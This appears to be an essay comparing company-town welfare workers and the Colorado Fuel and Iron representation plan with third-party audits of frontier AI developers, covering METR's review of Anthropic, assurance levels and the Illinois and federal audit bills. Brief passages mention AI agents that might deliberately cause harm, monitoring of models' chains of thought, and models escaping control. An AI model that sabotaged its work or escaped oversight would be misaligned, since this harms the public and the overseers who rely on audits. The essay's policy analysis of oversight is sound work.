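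Employers also had motives that conflicted with what many workers wanted. Mandell (2012) writes in *Allies or Antagonists?* that large corporations used welfare work to co-opt their employees' loyalties and pacify public anger. *Employee representation*, a book from the 1920s, describes a general intention to make workers loyal to the employer instead of to a union. Employers had not expected workers to resent benefits they could not control. After repeated failures, employers began to allow employee-run benefit societies and athletic associations, but even these did not guarantee loyalty.

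### An attempt to create a profession

By about 1910 a different group of reformers wanted to replace welfare work with personnel management, which meant handling hiring, training, promotion and dismissal systematically through one office. Many of them belonged to the Taylor Society, which promoted the scientific management of factories. Welfare secretaries had compared the firm to a family with the employer as father, but the new managers compared it to a market. One textbook likened the employment department to the purchasing department. The new managers kept the lunch rooms and athletic teams to attract good workers. Mandell argues that employers had justified their power over workers by a general duty to care for them, and that they kept this power when they adopted the market view and gave up the duty.

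Few firms were interested in employing welfare secretaries or personnel managers until the First World War. The Army's Ordnance Department then required its contractors to pay fair wages and provide decent working conditions, and the government required war contractors to employ personnel managers to see that they did. Employers still hired and paid these managers, but the government, a powerful customer, now insisted on the post and set the standards that the managers were supposed to apply.

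In the spring of 1918 the government opened a six-week course for employment managers at the University of Rochester, in New York State. Boyd Fisher, who ran the programme, wanted personnel management to become an independent profession. He arranged for a national meeting of employment managers to coincide with the first graduation that May. Twenty-four men graduated, and about 600 delegates attended. On the last day the delegates founded the National Association of Employment Managers. Fisher called the event a celebration of "governmental recognition of the professional status of the employment manager".

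A profession can make its members more independent if it has its own standards and can support those who refuse to break them. The Rochester course was a weak start because every student needed an employer as a sponsor. Students also needed shop-floor experience, and neither welfare work nor social work counted. This kept out most women, including many who had spent years dealing with workers' problems. Mary Gilson, Fisher's associate director and a respected personnel manager from Cleveland, tried to get women admitted, but her male colleagues strongly resisted.

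The requirement on war contractors did not give the managers lasting independence. Mandell writes that employers did not recognise them as independent professionals in the way many had hoped. She cites Sanford Jacoby's history *Employing Bureaucracy* (1985) on the strategies employers used to control the movement's liberal wing, which was most committed to making personnel management a profession.

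Personnel managers could still protect a worker from a foreman. Eilbirt describes their role in dismissals as "a judicial one", since the manager could review a case even though the foreman did not report to him. In a 1919 survey of 94 firms, 36 managers said that only the employment manager should have the right to discharge a worker, and another 14 agreed with qualifications. Most respondents were employment managers, so the survey is better evidence of the power they wanted than of the power they had. Where employment managers did get this power, a worker dismissed on a foreman's whim could appeal to them. This was a real check on the foremen's absolute power, to which labor leaders had long objected. But the employment manager worked for the same company, which could overrule or dismiss him.

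### The Colorado plan

The Colorado Fuel and Iron Company tried to solve this problem by letting the workers elect people to speak for them. It operated more than twenty coal mines and was both landlord and employer in its mining camps. During a long and bitter strike that began in 1913, the company's largest stockholder, John D. Rockefeller Jr., asked W. L. Mackenzie King, a former Canadian minister of labour, for a plan to prevent another. The miners approved King's plan by majority vote in October 1915.

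Both men blamed the strike on the loss of personal contact between managers and workers. The camps were remote, and a superintendent could treat miners unjustly without his superiors hearing of it. *The Personal Relation in Industry* (Rockefeller, 1923) contains the full plan. Miners in each camp elected representatives by secret ballot, one for every 150 workers and at least two per camp. The company promised not to discriminate against union members and to let miners shop where they liked. It kept the right to hire, discharge and direct its workforce, except where the plan expressly limited that right.

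Suppose a miner thought that the company had underpaid him for clearing fallen rock. The plan gave him a series of steps:

1. He first had to take the matter to the mine superintendent, either in person or through his elected representative.
2. If that failed, he could go to the president's industrial representative, a company official who had to visit every camp at least once every three months.
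3. He then had two weeks to appeal to the higher officers, beginning with the division superintendent and ending with the president of the company.
4. If they did not settle it, the employees' representatives or the president could send the dispute to a joint committee for the district. The president chose three of its members and the employees' representatives chose the other three. A majority decision was binding.
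5. If the committee could not reach a majority decision, a majority of its members could agree to bring in an umpire, whose decision was also binding.
6. If there was still no settlement, the dispute went to binding arbitration, provided that both sides agreed. Otherwise Colorado's Industrial Commission, a state agency, investigated it.

The miner needed a majority of four on the committee of six, so even if all three of the workers' members supported him, he needed at least one vote from the members chosen by the company's president. The workers' members also needed a fourth vote to call in an umpire, and arbitration required the company's consent. The miner could get an outside investigation without that consent, but the plan did not commit the company to obeying the findings.

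The plan went further on two matters. A representative who believed the company had punished him for his work could appeal to the Industrial Commission, and the company had to make whatever reparation the commission thought just. When a camp needed a new doctor, the employees' representatives helped choose him and signed his contract, whereas at Pullman the company alone had chosen the doctor.

The company paid for the whole scheme, including the representatives' travel and the wages they lost while attending meetings. Employees could pay their representatives extra.

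### What the investigators found

The Russell Sage Foundation, a charity that studied social conditions, sent Ben Selekman to Colorado in November 1919. He spent five months there, visiting every mining camp and interviewing miners, foremen and company officials. In 1921 his colleague Mary Van Kleeck, who had helped write the Ordnance Department's wartime labor standards, spent six days going through a draft with the company's officers and then visited 23 of the 25 mines to recheck whatever they disputed. Company officials went with her to the camps but stayed out of her interviews. The investigators refused the company's request for the names of miners who had criticised it. The mine workers' union approved the final text as a whole. The company and Rockefeller still disagreed with many of its conclusions, but the foundation published it.

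In *Employes' Representation in Coal Mines*, Selekman and Van Kleeck (1924) credited the company with good housing, better schools and a happier and healthier life in the camps. They also found that it no longer forced miners to buy from its stores or used its old influence in county and state politics, and that it had limited the superintendents' power to dismiss men. Managers and miners got on better. But they concluded that the improvements had come mainly from management's initiative and that the joint committees gave employees no responsibility for decisions.

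The plan worked less well as a channel for grievances. The investigators found complaints that nobody had taken to the president's industrial representative, and some that the miners' representatives knew about and had not acted on. The miners had elected these representatives, but they still worked in the mines, and as employees whom the company could dismiss, they did not feel free to oppose the company on another miner's behalf. The right of appeal to the state commission evidently did not reassure them enough.

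Some employees suggested a full-time general representative paid by the miners, and the company accepted the idea. The miners voted it down, partly because a senior manager had campaigned for it. Some doubted that one man could achieve much. They would also have had to elect a fellow miner, who they thought would be as weak as the existing representatives.

The plan did least about wages. The company usually copied its competitors' rates, and the United Mine Workers, the national miners' union, had led the effort to secure every increase since 1915. The company refused to recognise the union or let it meet in the camps. When the union called a national strike in 1919, an average of 62 percent of the company's miners stayed away from work.

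In 1921 the company cut wages by 30 percent without following its competitors. State law required thirty days' notice of a cut unless the employees agreed to it. The company showed their agreement with a petition that miners had signed individually at the mines. The miners still went on strike. The Industrial Commission ruled that the company had acted legally, and the miners struck again, but the cut remained.

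Selekman and Van Kleeck called the plan an incomplete experiment. They thought a company committee could handle local disputes, but that miners needed a union when their wages depended on what their employer's competitors paid. By then the plan had many imitators. The Helena Independent's report on the study, *Colorado Method Has Done Much But Is Not Yet Real Success* (1925), put the number of companies with similar schemes at about 1,000. In Colorado the miners had joined another national strike in 1922, and the company restored the 30 percent after it was settled.

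## What AI auditors examine, who hires them and who sees the results

In the Russell Sage Foundation's Colorado study, outsiders checked a company's claims and published what they found, much as auditors would. A few organisations now do similar work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, though the developer often has some say over what the auditors publish.

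*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Under this definition, a researcher who probes a public chatbot without such access is not auditing, though the work is useful. Most of the outside work that developers have allowed so far meets only part of this definition.

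### One review from start to finish

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May 2026. The review examines only the argument about automated research and development made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models doing researchers' work well enough to lead to a catastrophe. The review does not cover the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

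The work began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential document. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also drew on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) had received an unredacted copy of that report for the earlier review. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April.

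Claude models had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey that 16 employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 1 percent or at 45 percent. METR objected that this range was far too wide to support a claim of very low risk.

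Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It added that people may feel less free to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

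METR also had a more basic objection to the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out a model that could do all the research by itself. But a model that ran every experiment while humans only chose the direction could still speed up AI development enormously, and METR thought this could lead to the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own earlier measurements of Claude models and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the risk report's evidence alone. An auditor could not draw on public use to assess a model that nobody outside the company had used yet.

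Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review because METR was still trying out the process. METR wants to remove this right from future agreements. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked the review for sensitive information before publication, and it made no redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared.

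METR published two versions of its review. The updated one omits the objection about the employee who had not answered, because METR expected Anthropic to correct that passage. On its page introducing the review, METR (2026) recommends the original, in which it judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

Anthropic let METR publish plain criticism, which is some evidence that a developer will tolerate it. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether a developer would use its veto if a reviewer found that a model already on sale was dangerous.

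### What an outside check can establish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, which are leading AI developers, use outside assessors, and gives three purposes. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. An assessor can also test the model with different methods, for example by trying to get around its safeguards, or supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks.

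METR mostly did the confirming kind of review, examining the design of Anthropic's survey and the reasoning Anthropic based on it. The forum notes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in carrying them out, which may surface only when an outsider repeats the test. However, repeating a badly designed test can produce the same misleading result.

An assessor who supplies extra expertise works on the developer's evaluation instead of judging it. This is true of a biologist whom a developer hires to design a test, even if the test makes the model much safer. Tolman's social engineer, whom an employer called in for advice, was in a similar position.

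The forum says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges when that is, which is practical because it knows when a model is ready to test and which results are close to a dangerous threshold. But this also lets the company leave an awkward subject out of the assessor's brief. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

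They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust. The last column of the table lists the gaps that seem to follow from their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Problems in how the company makes decisions or uses its models internally, and anything it leaves out |
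| AAL-2 | Looks at risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Deliberate concealment, and errors in whatever the auditor still takes on trust |
| AAL-3 | Examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deception careful enough to survive those checks |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough directly to rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusion | Risks that neither the company nor the auditor knows how to look for |

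The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it for all frontier developers. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

Anthropic's survey shows what the levels could mean in practice. METR worked from the questions and the company's summaries of its follow-up conversations. An auditor who took less on trust might read the original answers and interview the five employees privately. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to make sure there was no second survey with worse results. That would require access to a large part of the company's records, which a developer has commercial and security reasons to protect.

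Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and his co-authors warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. METR had to add a note that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

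The proposal covers many harms that matter to ordinary users. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, the theft of models or data, errors that hurt the user or other people, and problems such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. But the proposal applies only to companies that develop frontier systems. It would not cover an employer that screens applicants with another company's model, so an applicant could be unfairly rejected even if the model's supplier had passed its audit. The proposal calls for separate assessments of such uses.

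Both accounts come from interested parties. The forum represents the companies that auditors would examine. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both assess AI models, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and such organisations would gain work if audits became common. The paper says that its authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

### Terms that each company negotiates

Brundage and his co-authors write that developers usually grant confidential access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A reader of the assessment may therefore not know whether the developer paid for it, which subjects the developer excluded, or who could have stopped publication. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and want standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also suggest waiting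 periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

The same two organisations can work together on different terms. While METR was working on Anthropic's risk report, it was also running a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses whether AI agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

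METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts about the pilot, each company could approve which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, although Anthropic could veto a different METR publication that spring. METR also stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing from the public version that was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious problem.

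The pilot also included several developers. Brundage and his co-authors see this as an advantage of outside auditors, who can compare companies and spread good practices between them. A developer's own safety team knows its models better but rarely sees a competitor's.

Governments do some of this testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they found safety problems which the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so they don't depend on fees from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues for private auditors, because governments alone are unlikely to have enough expertise or move fast enough.

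Someone within a developer, but outside its management, could also call for an audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, may request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and that it should next time. In principle, such a trust could appoint a reviewer whom management would not have chosen, but this gives users little protection as long as the trust doesn't use the power.

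### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will make audits mandatory for some developers from 2028. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this part of the law.

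Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

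The Act's definitions do not cover what counts as a financial interest. If a firm earned $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $10 million from advising it on other matters, it is unclear whether the advisory work would disqualify the firm. The audit rules also let the developer choose a new auditor every year, even if its only reason is that it disliked the previous report.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. These restrictions protect the developer's secrets, but strict limits on notes could make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding.

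If an auditor found that a developer had released a model without doing the safety assessment its own framework promised, the auditor would describe the lapse, explain why it happened and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit rules give the auditor no power to delay a release or order a change.

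The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe and justify them. The state can also request the audit report, but is entitled only to a redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would still see only the redacted version. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain an unredacted copy sometimes, since they included this exemption.

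The audit concerns catastrophic risks, which the Act defines narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A biased hiring tool could reject thousands of people without meeting this definition.

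The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, publishes the required information about new models and tells the truth about catastrophic risk. The developer writes its own framework, which must address ten topics, including outside assessment and internal use of models. It has considerable freedom in what it promises under each topic, so a company that promised little and kept its promises could pass the audit.

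The other two states with similar laws, California and New York, do not require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the main duties in the Illinois law closely follow theirs. Without a required audit, regulators and residents in California and New York have to rely more on the developer's own account of whether it has followed its framework.

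A California bill called the Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### A licensed verifier

Congress has been considering a stronger kind of auditor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation.

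A verifier would check whether a company had kept its promises and judge whether its safeguards were good enough, which the bill defined as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would stop developers from passing by promising little. The judgement would be difficult, because the verifier would have to weigh benefits to many people against a small chance of mass deaths, and the bill gave no formula for doing so.

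The process would run as follows:

1. An official in the Commerce Department licenses the verifier after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.
2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same moment.
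4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the government, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, which the verifier could not do itself.

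Under the July bill, the developer and the government would receive the final report at the same time. This would make a large difference to publication, because the developer could not keep the report from the government. Officials could also read the unredacted version, order an extra assessment and review redactions they thought too broad. By contrast, Anthropic could have prevented METR's review from reaching anybody, and an Illinois developer will receive its audit up to 30 days before the state does.

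The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to retain. If several were available, it might prefer the most lenient, and the bill set no minimum term that would protect a strict one from replacement. The bill's main protection against leniency was that the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, or if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could avoid this penalty by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out, which would give it a good reason to report problems in writing.

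Under the bill, people harmed in a catastrophe caused by a model could sue the licensed verifier that had assessed it only if the verifier's own wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection may be necessary, because a small organisation might refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. But victims would have to depend on the government to punish a careless verifier.

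The July bill would also have prevented states from making new rules on auditing AI developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same two sponsors, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

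By early December the sponsors had revised the bill, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced a rival, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model.

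### Who wants audits, and who could do them

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* listed policymakers, industry leaders and campaigners among those asking for independent assessments. Their reasons differ. Brundage and his co-authors argue that developers have a conflict of interest because they are racing to release the same products they must judge for safety. They cite pressure on internal safety teams to approve models in time for a launch. Since many details must stay secret for commercial or security reasons, they think someone trustworthy has to examine those details on the public's behalf.

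Audits could also benefit developers by helping them win cautious customers, obtain insurance and defend themselves in court, according to the same paper. A company that pays for careful audits while its competitors do not is at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to support a rule for everyone. OpenAI endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. A statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a single national standard that would protect the public without slowing innovation, and Representative Scott Franklin praised the act for leaving smaller companies alone.

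The industry's support for the Illinois audit law makes some people wary. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the law, and describes it as rare for companies to stand beside the legislators regulating them. The companies may sincerely want outside checks, or they may prefer a mild law to a strict one.

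Anthropic's later conduct gave sceptics some reason for doubt. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model.

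The Malackowskis' main complaint is that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Frontier Model Forum had written a year earlier that the field lacked technical standards for testing frontier models and that few organisations could do rigorous assessments. Without agreed standards, two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions, and it would be hard to show that either had done the job badly.

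Supporters can answer that Illinois left until 2028 for a profession to form, and that few people will train as AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. Brundage and his co-authors propose an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit body that would have government-approved standards and could discipline bad auditors. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

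The White House has allowed much less time. A group there called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers will have to choose from the few organisations that already do this work, or from newcomers with little experience.

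## How an auditor's role differs from a company-town professional's

A developer that hires an outside auditor often pays for the audit as well, which is a common reason for doubting that auditors can protect anybody from developers. Comparisons with company towns usually turn this doubt into an argument:

1. A buffer must be independent of the powerful party.
2. Developers pay the auditors of AI.
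3. Employers did not pay the professionals in company towns.
4. So only the company-town professionals could have been buffers.

The argument also needs an assumption that it leaves out, which is that nobody can be independent of whoever pays them.

### What payment does not explain

Employers paid the professionals in company towns. Jared Torrance paid for Olmsted's plan, and Filene's had Diana Hirschler on its staff. The Young Men's Christian Association secretary came closest to being an exception, but his branch also got some of its money from the company.

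AI auditors depend only partly on developers for money. Philanthropists and frontier AI companies together fund most of the organisations that assess AI, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor funded mainly by donations would depend less on a developer's money than a welfare secretary depended on her salary.

Company-town professionals could be buffers even though the company paid them, and so can auditors paid by a developer, as long as they are not controlled by the person whose decision is in dispute. Paying someone is only one way to control them. A personnel manager on the company's payroll could sometimes overturn a foreman's decision to dismiss a worker, because the foreman had no hold over him. The same manager would have been little use in a quarrel with the company's president.

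The argument works better without any claim about payment:

1. To protect people from a decision, a buffer must be able to change or delay it, or bring it before somebody who can, even if the powerful party objects.
2. Company-town professionals could not do this for wages and rents, because the employer could overrule them and they usually reported only to him.
3. An auditor cannot change a developer's decision either, but the auditor's findings can go to people whom the developer does not control.
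4. So an auditor can form part of a buffer if the findings reach somebody with the power to act on them.

The claim that an auditor's findings can reach people outside the developer is the weak point, because it depends on the contract or law behind the audit. A developer with a veto over publication can block the findings.

### The roles side by side

The table compares the usual arrangements. Some individual cases were better or worse.

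| | Planner or architect | Welfare secretary or personnel manager | Third-party auditor of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides or reports | Decided on streets and houses, if the employer approved | Ran services, and in some firms could reverse a dismissal | Reports and recommends |
| Timing | Before anybody moved in | While workers were living with the problem | Sometimes before a release, often after a change |
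| Owes a duty to | The client, and the standards of the profession | The employer | The developer under contract, and the public where a law or profession requires it |
| Findings go to | The employer | The employer | The developer, sometimes a regulator, and the public in shortened form |
| Who can dismiss | The employer | The employer | Usually the developer, by choosing somebody else next time |
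| What affected people can do next | Refuse to buy the house | Complain to the same employer, or strike | Use whatever the auditor published to leave, complain or sue |

The planner had an advantage in timing that auditors often lack. Brundage and his co-authors write that developers frequently change their systems without giving outsiders early access, or grant access only once the change is in use. They want developers to warn auditors of coming changes and a major release or serious incident to trigger a new review. Under those terms an auditor might catch a problem before it reached anybody, but otherwise may find out about a change on the same day as the users.

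Auditors do have one small power of decision, which is to refuse to vouch for a claim. If a company withholds information without a good reason, Brundage and his co-authors think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Secrecy then harms the company. An architect who disliked a developer's plans could resign, but the public learned much less from his resignation.

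The auditor owes its legal duties mostly to the developer. An auditor who leaks a secret can be sued for breach of contract, and Brundage and his co-authors also worry that a company might sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to hold liable. A user harmed by a careless audit usually has no contract with the auditor and would need another legal ground to sue.

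Users also see the least of an audit's results. Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The public, including users, gets a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The company may write this summary itself if the auditor attests that it is fair. Users would still get more information than Pullman tenants got from the company doctor's reports.

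Even an auditor whose terms of engagement are good has a reason to stay friendly with the developer. Today's assessments are mostly voluntary, so a developer can decline to let a critical assessor see its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as a possible source of pressure to soften findings, and it would affect even an auditor who took no money from the developer. An auditor funded by donations would keep its income, unlike a welfare secretary who lost her post, but it would lose the access that made its work worth funding.

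### A wage cut in a company town

The earlier example helps show how much these differences matter. An employer that is also a household's landlord cuts the household's pay from $50 a month to $37.50 but keeps the rent at $15.

Suppose the planner who laid out the streets is now working on a different town, and the company employs a town manager who runs the clubs, visits the sick and may let a tenant in difficulty pay late. The household complains to the manager, who lets it skip a month's rent. It now has $37.50 to live on, slightly more than the $35 it had left before the cut, but the next month it owes $30. If the manager instead lowers the rent to $11.25 without permission, the company can restore the old rent and replace the manager.

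The planner's one chance to help came before anybody moved in, when he could have urged the company to write leases that set the rent at 30 percent of a tenant's pay. The company might have agreed in a good year, when the clause seemed unlikely to cost much. The rent would have fallen to $11.25 automatically, whoever was managing the town. But a planner whose expertise was in things like street widths would have had to think of the clause, and the company would have had to accept it.

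Now suppose there is no manager, only an auditor who may read the company's books and publish what they show. The audit takes two months, and by the time the report comes out, the household has lost $25 in wages and is still paying $15 in rent. The auditor reports that rent has risen from 30 to 40 percent of the tenants' pay and that the company raised its dividend in the same period. The tenants already knew their rent and wages, but they did not know about the dividend.

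The report does not lower anyone's rent by itself. It could help a union bargain or lead a legislator to hold a hearing. It could also have no effect, because the company would be free to ignore it, just as employers were free to ignore the Strike Commission's advice.

The manager immediately gives one household a month's relief but doesn't change the company's policy. The auditor's report doesn't help that household at first, though it may lead to changes that help every tenant. Which is better depends on who reads the report and what they can do about it. If only the company's directors read it, the tenants would probably have been better off with the manager.

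### A cheaper chatbot

Suppose a woman with poor eyesight pays $20 a month for a chatbot that reads her medicine labels and keeps two years of notes about her prescriptions. The developer switches the chatbot to a cheaper model but charges her the same price. The old model misread one label in 200, and the new one misreads one in 50. If she scans 200 labels a year, she can expect four mistakes instead of one.

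A manager inside the company who was responsible for looking after users would have some advantages. She might hear about the change weeks before it happened and argue against it. Afterwards she could give the woman a refund, or put her back on the old model for a while if the company allowed it. But if the executives wanted the savings, they could overrule the manager.

An auditor who had approved the old model would have to start again, because the approval would no longer apply. Suppose the auditor runs an automatic test on the public version every night, using the same thousand labels. On the night of the change, the number of errors rises from about five to about 20, and the auditor publishes the result the next morning. Brundage and his co-authors want continuous monitoring of this kind for the parts of a system that change fastest.

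The woman can use this information even if the developer does nothing. She can ask a pharmacist to check her labels, or move to another chatbot. Without it, she may not know that anything has changed until she takes the wrong pill. The tenant could already see exactly how much he had lost, but had no way to get it back. This difference is a good reason to think that publication can do more for users of AI than it could have done for tenants.

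It would do so only if somebody had asked the auditor to test for ordinary mistakes, and the Illinois audits, which cover catastrophic risk, will not test for those. The woman also couldn't learn from the nightly test which of her labels the chatbot had misread, because auditors look for patterns across many cases. Somebody else would have to handle her complaint, as a personnel manager handled one worker's dismissal.

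### Who can leave

People's ability to act on an auditor's findings depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere, which was hard in a company town. *Housing by Employers in the United States* (Magnusson, 1920), a federal survey of 213 companies, described the towns as "closed" because they were private property. The company handled the streets, lighting, sanitary rules and policing, and there was "a distinct absence of self-government". The survey concentrated on the better towns, so this finding is not due to the worst ones.

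Losing the job could also mean losing the house. OnLabor's *Employer-Assisted Housing for Renters*, which discusses present-day employers who house their staff, points out that a threat to fire such a worker is also an implied threat of eviction, and that a dispute about the housing could put the job at risk. When Magnusson surveyed employers about what they had gained from providing houses, some named better control of labor, including more freedom to hire and discharge. That answer ranked eighth of fourteen by frequency, well behind a better class of workman and a steadier supply of labor.

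Some coal miners were worse off than Pullman workers, who could rent in Chicago, because coal companies opened mines in places where there was nowhere else to live. *The Company Town*, an economic history of such settlements, reports that a larger share of miners lived in company towns in thinly settled regions than in more settled ones.

Most chatbot users can leave much more easily than company-town residents could. The woman with the medicines can cancel her subscription in a few minutes and keep her home and her job. She would lose two years of notes unless the developer let her export them, and she would have to learn to trust another system. People who rely on a chatbot for company may find it even harder to replace. But if there are several good alternatives, a developer can lose customers over a critical audit, which gives it a reason to fix the problem.

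A job applicant rejected by an employer's software is in a weaker position than a subscriber, because she did not choose the software and cannot cancel it. She can apply elsewhere, but other employers may use the same product without her knowing. For her, as for the tenant, learning that a system is unfair is little help unless she can appeal or somebody can make the employer stop using it. An auditor who is only allowed to publish findings is therefore most useful to people who already have alternatives.

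### Should an auditor mediate at all?

Some would say auditors should not be buffers. A mediator looks for terms both sides can accept, and may have to keep confidences and soften hard words to reach them. An auditor has to report what the evidence shows, even if both sides hate it. Suppose the auditor who discovered the misread labels then negotiated a deal in which the developer kept the old model running for customers with poor sight. At the next audit, the same auditor would have to judge an arrangement they had helped design. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for strict boundaries between auditing and consulting for a similar reason.

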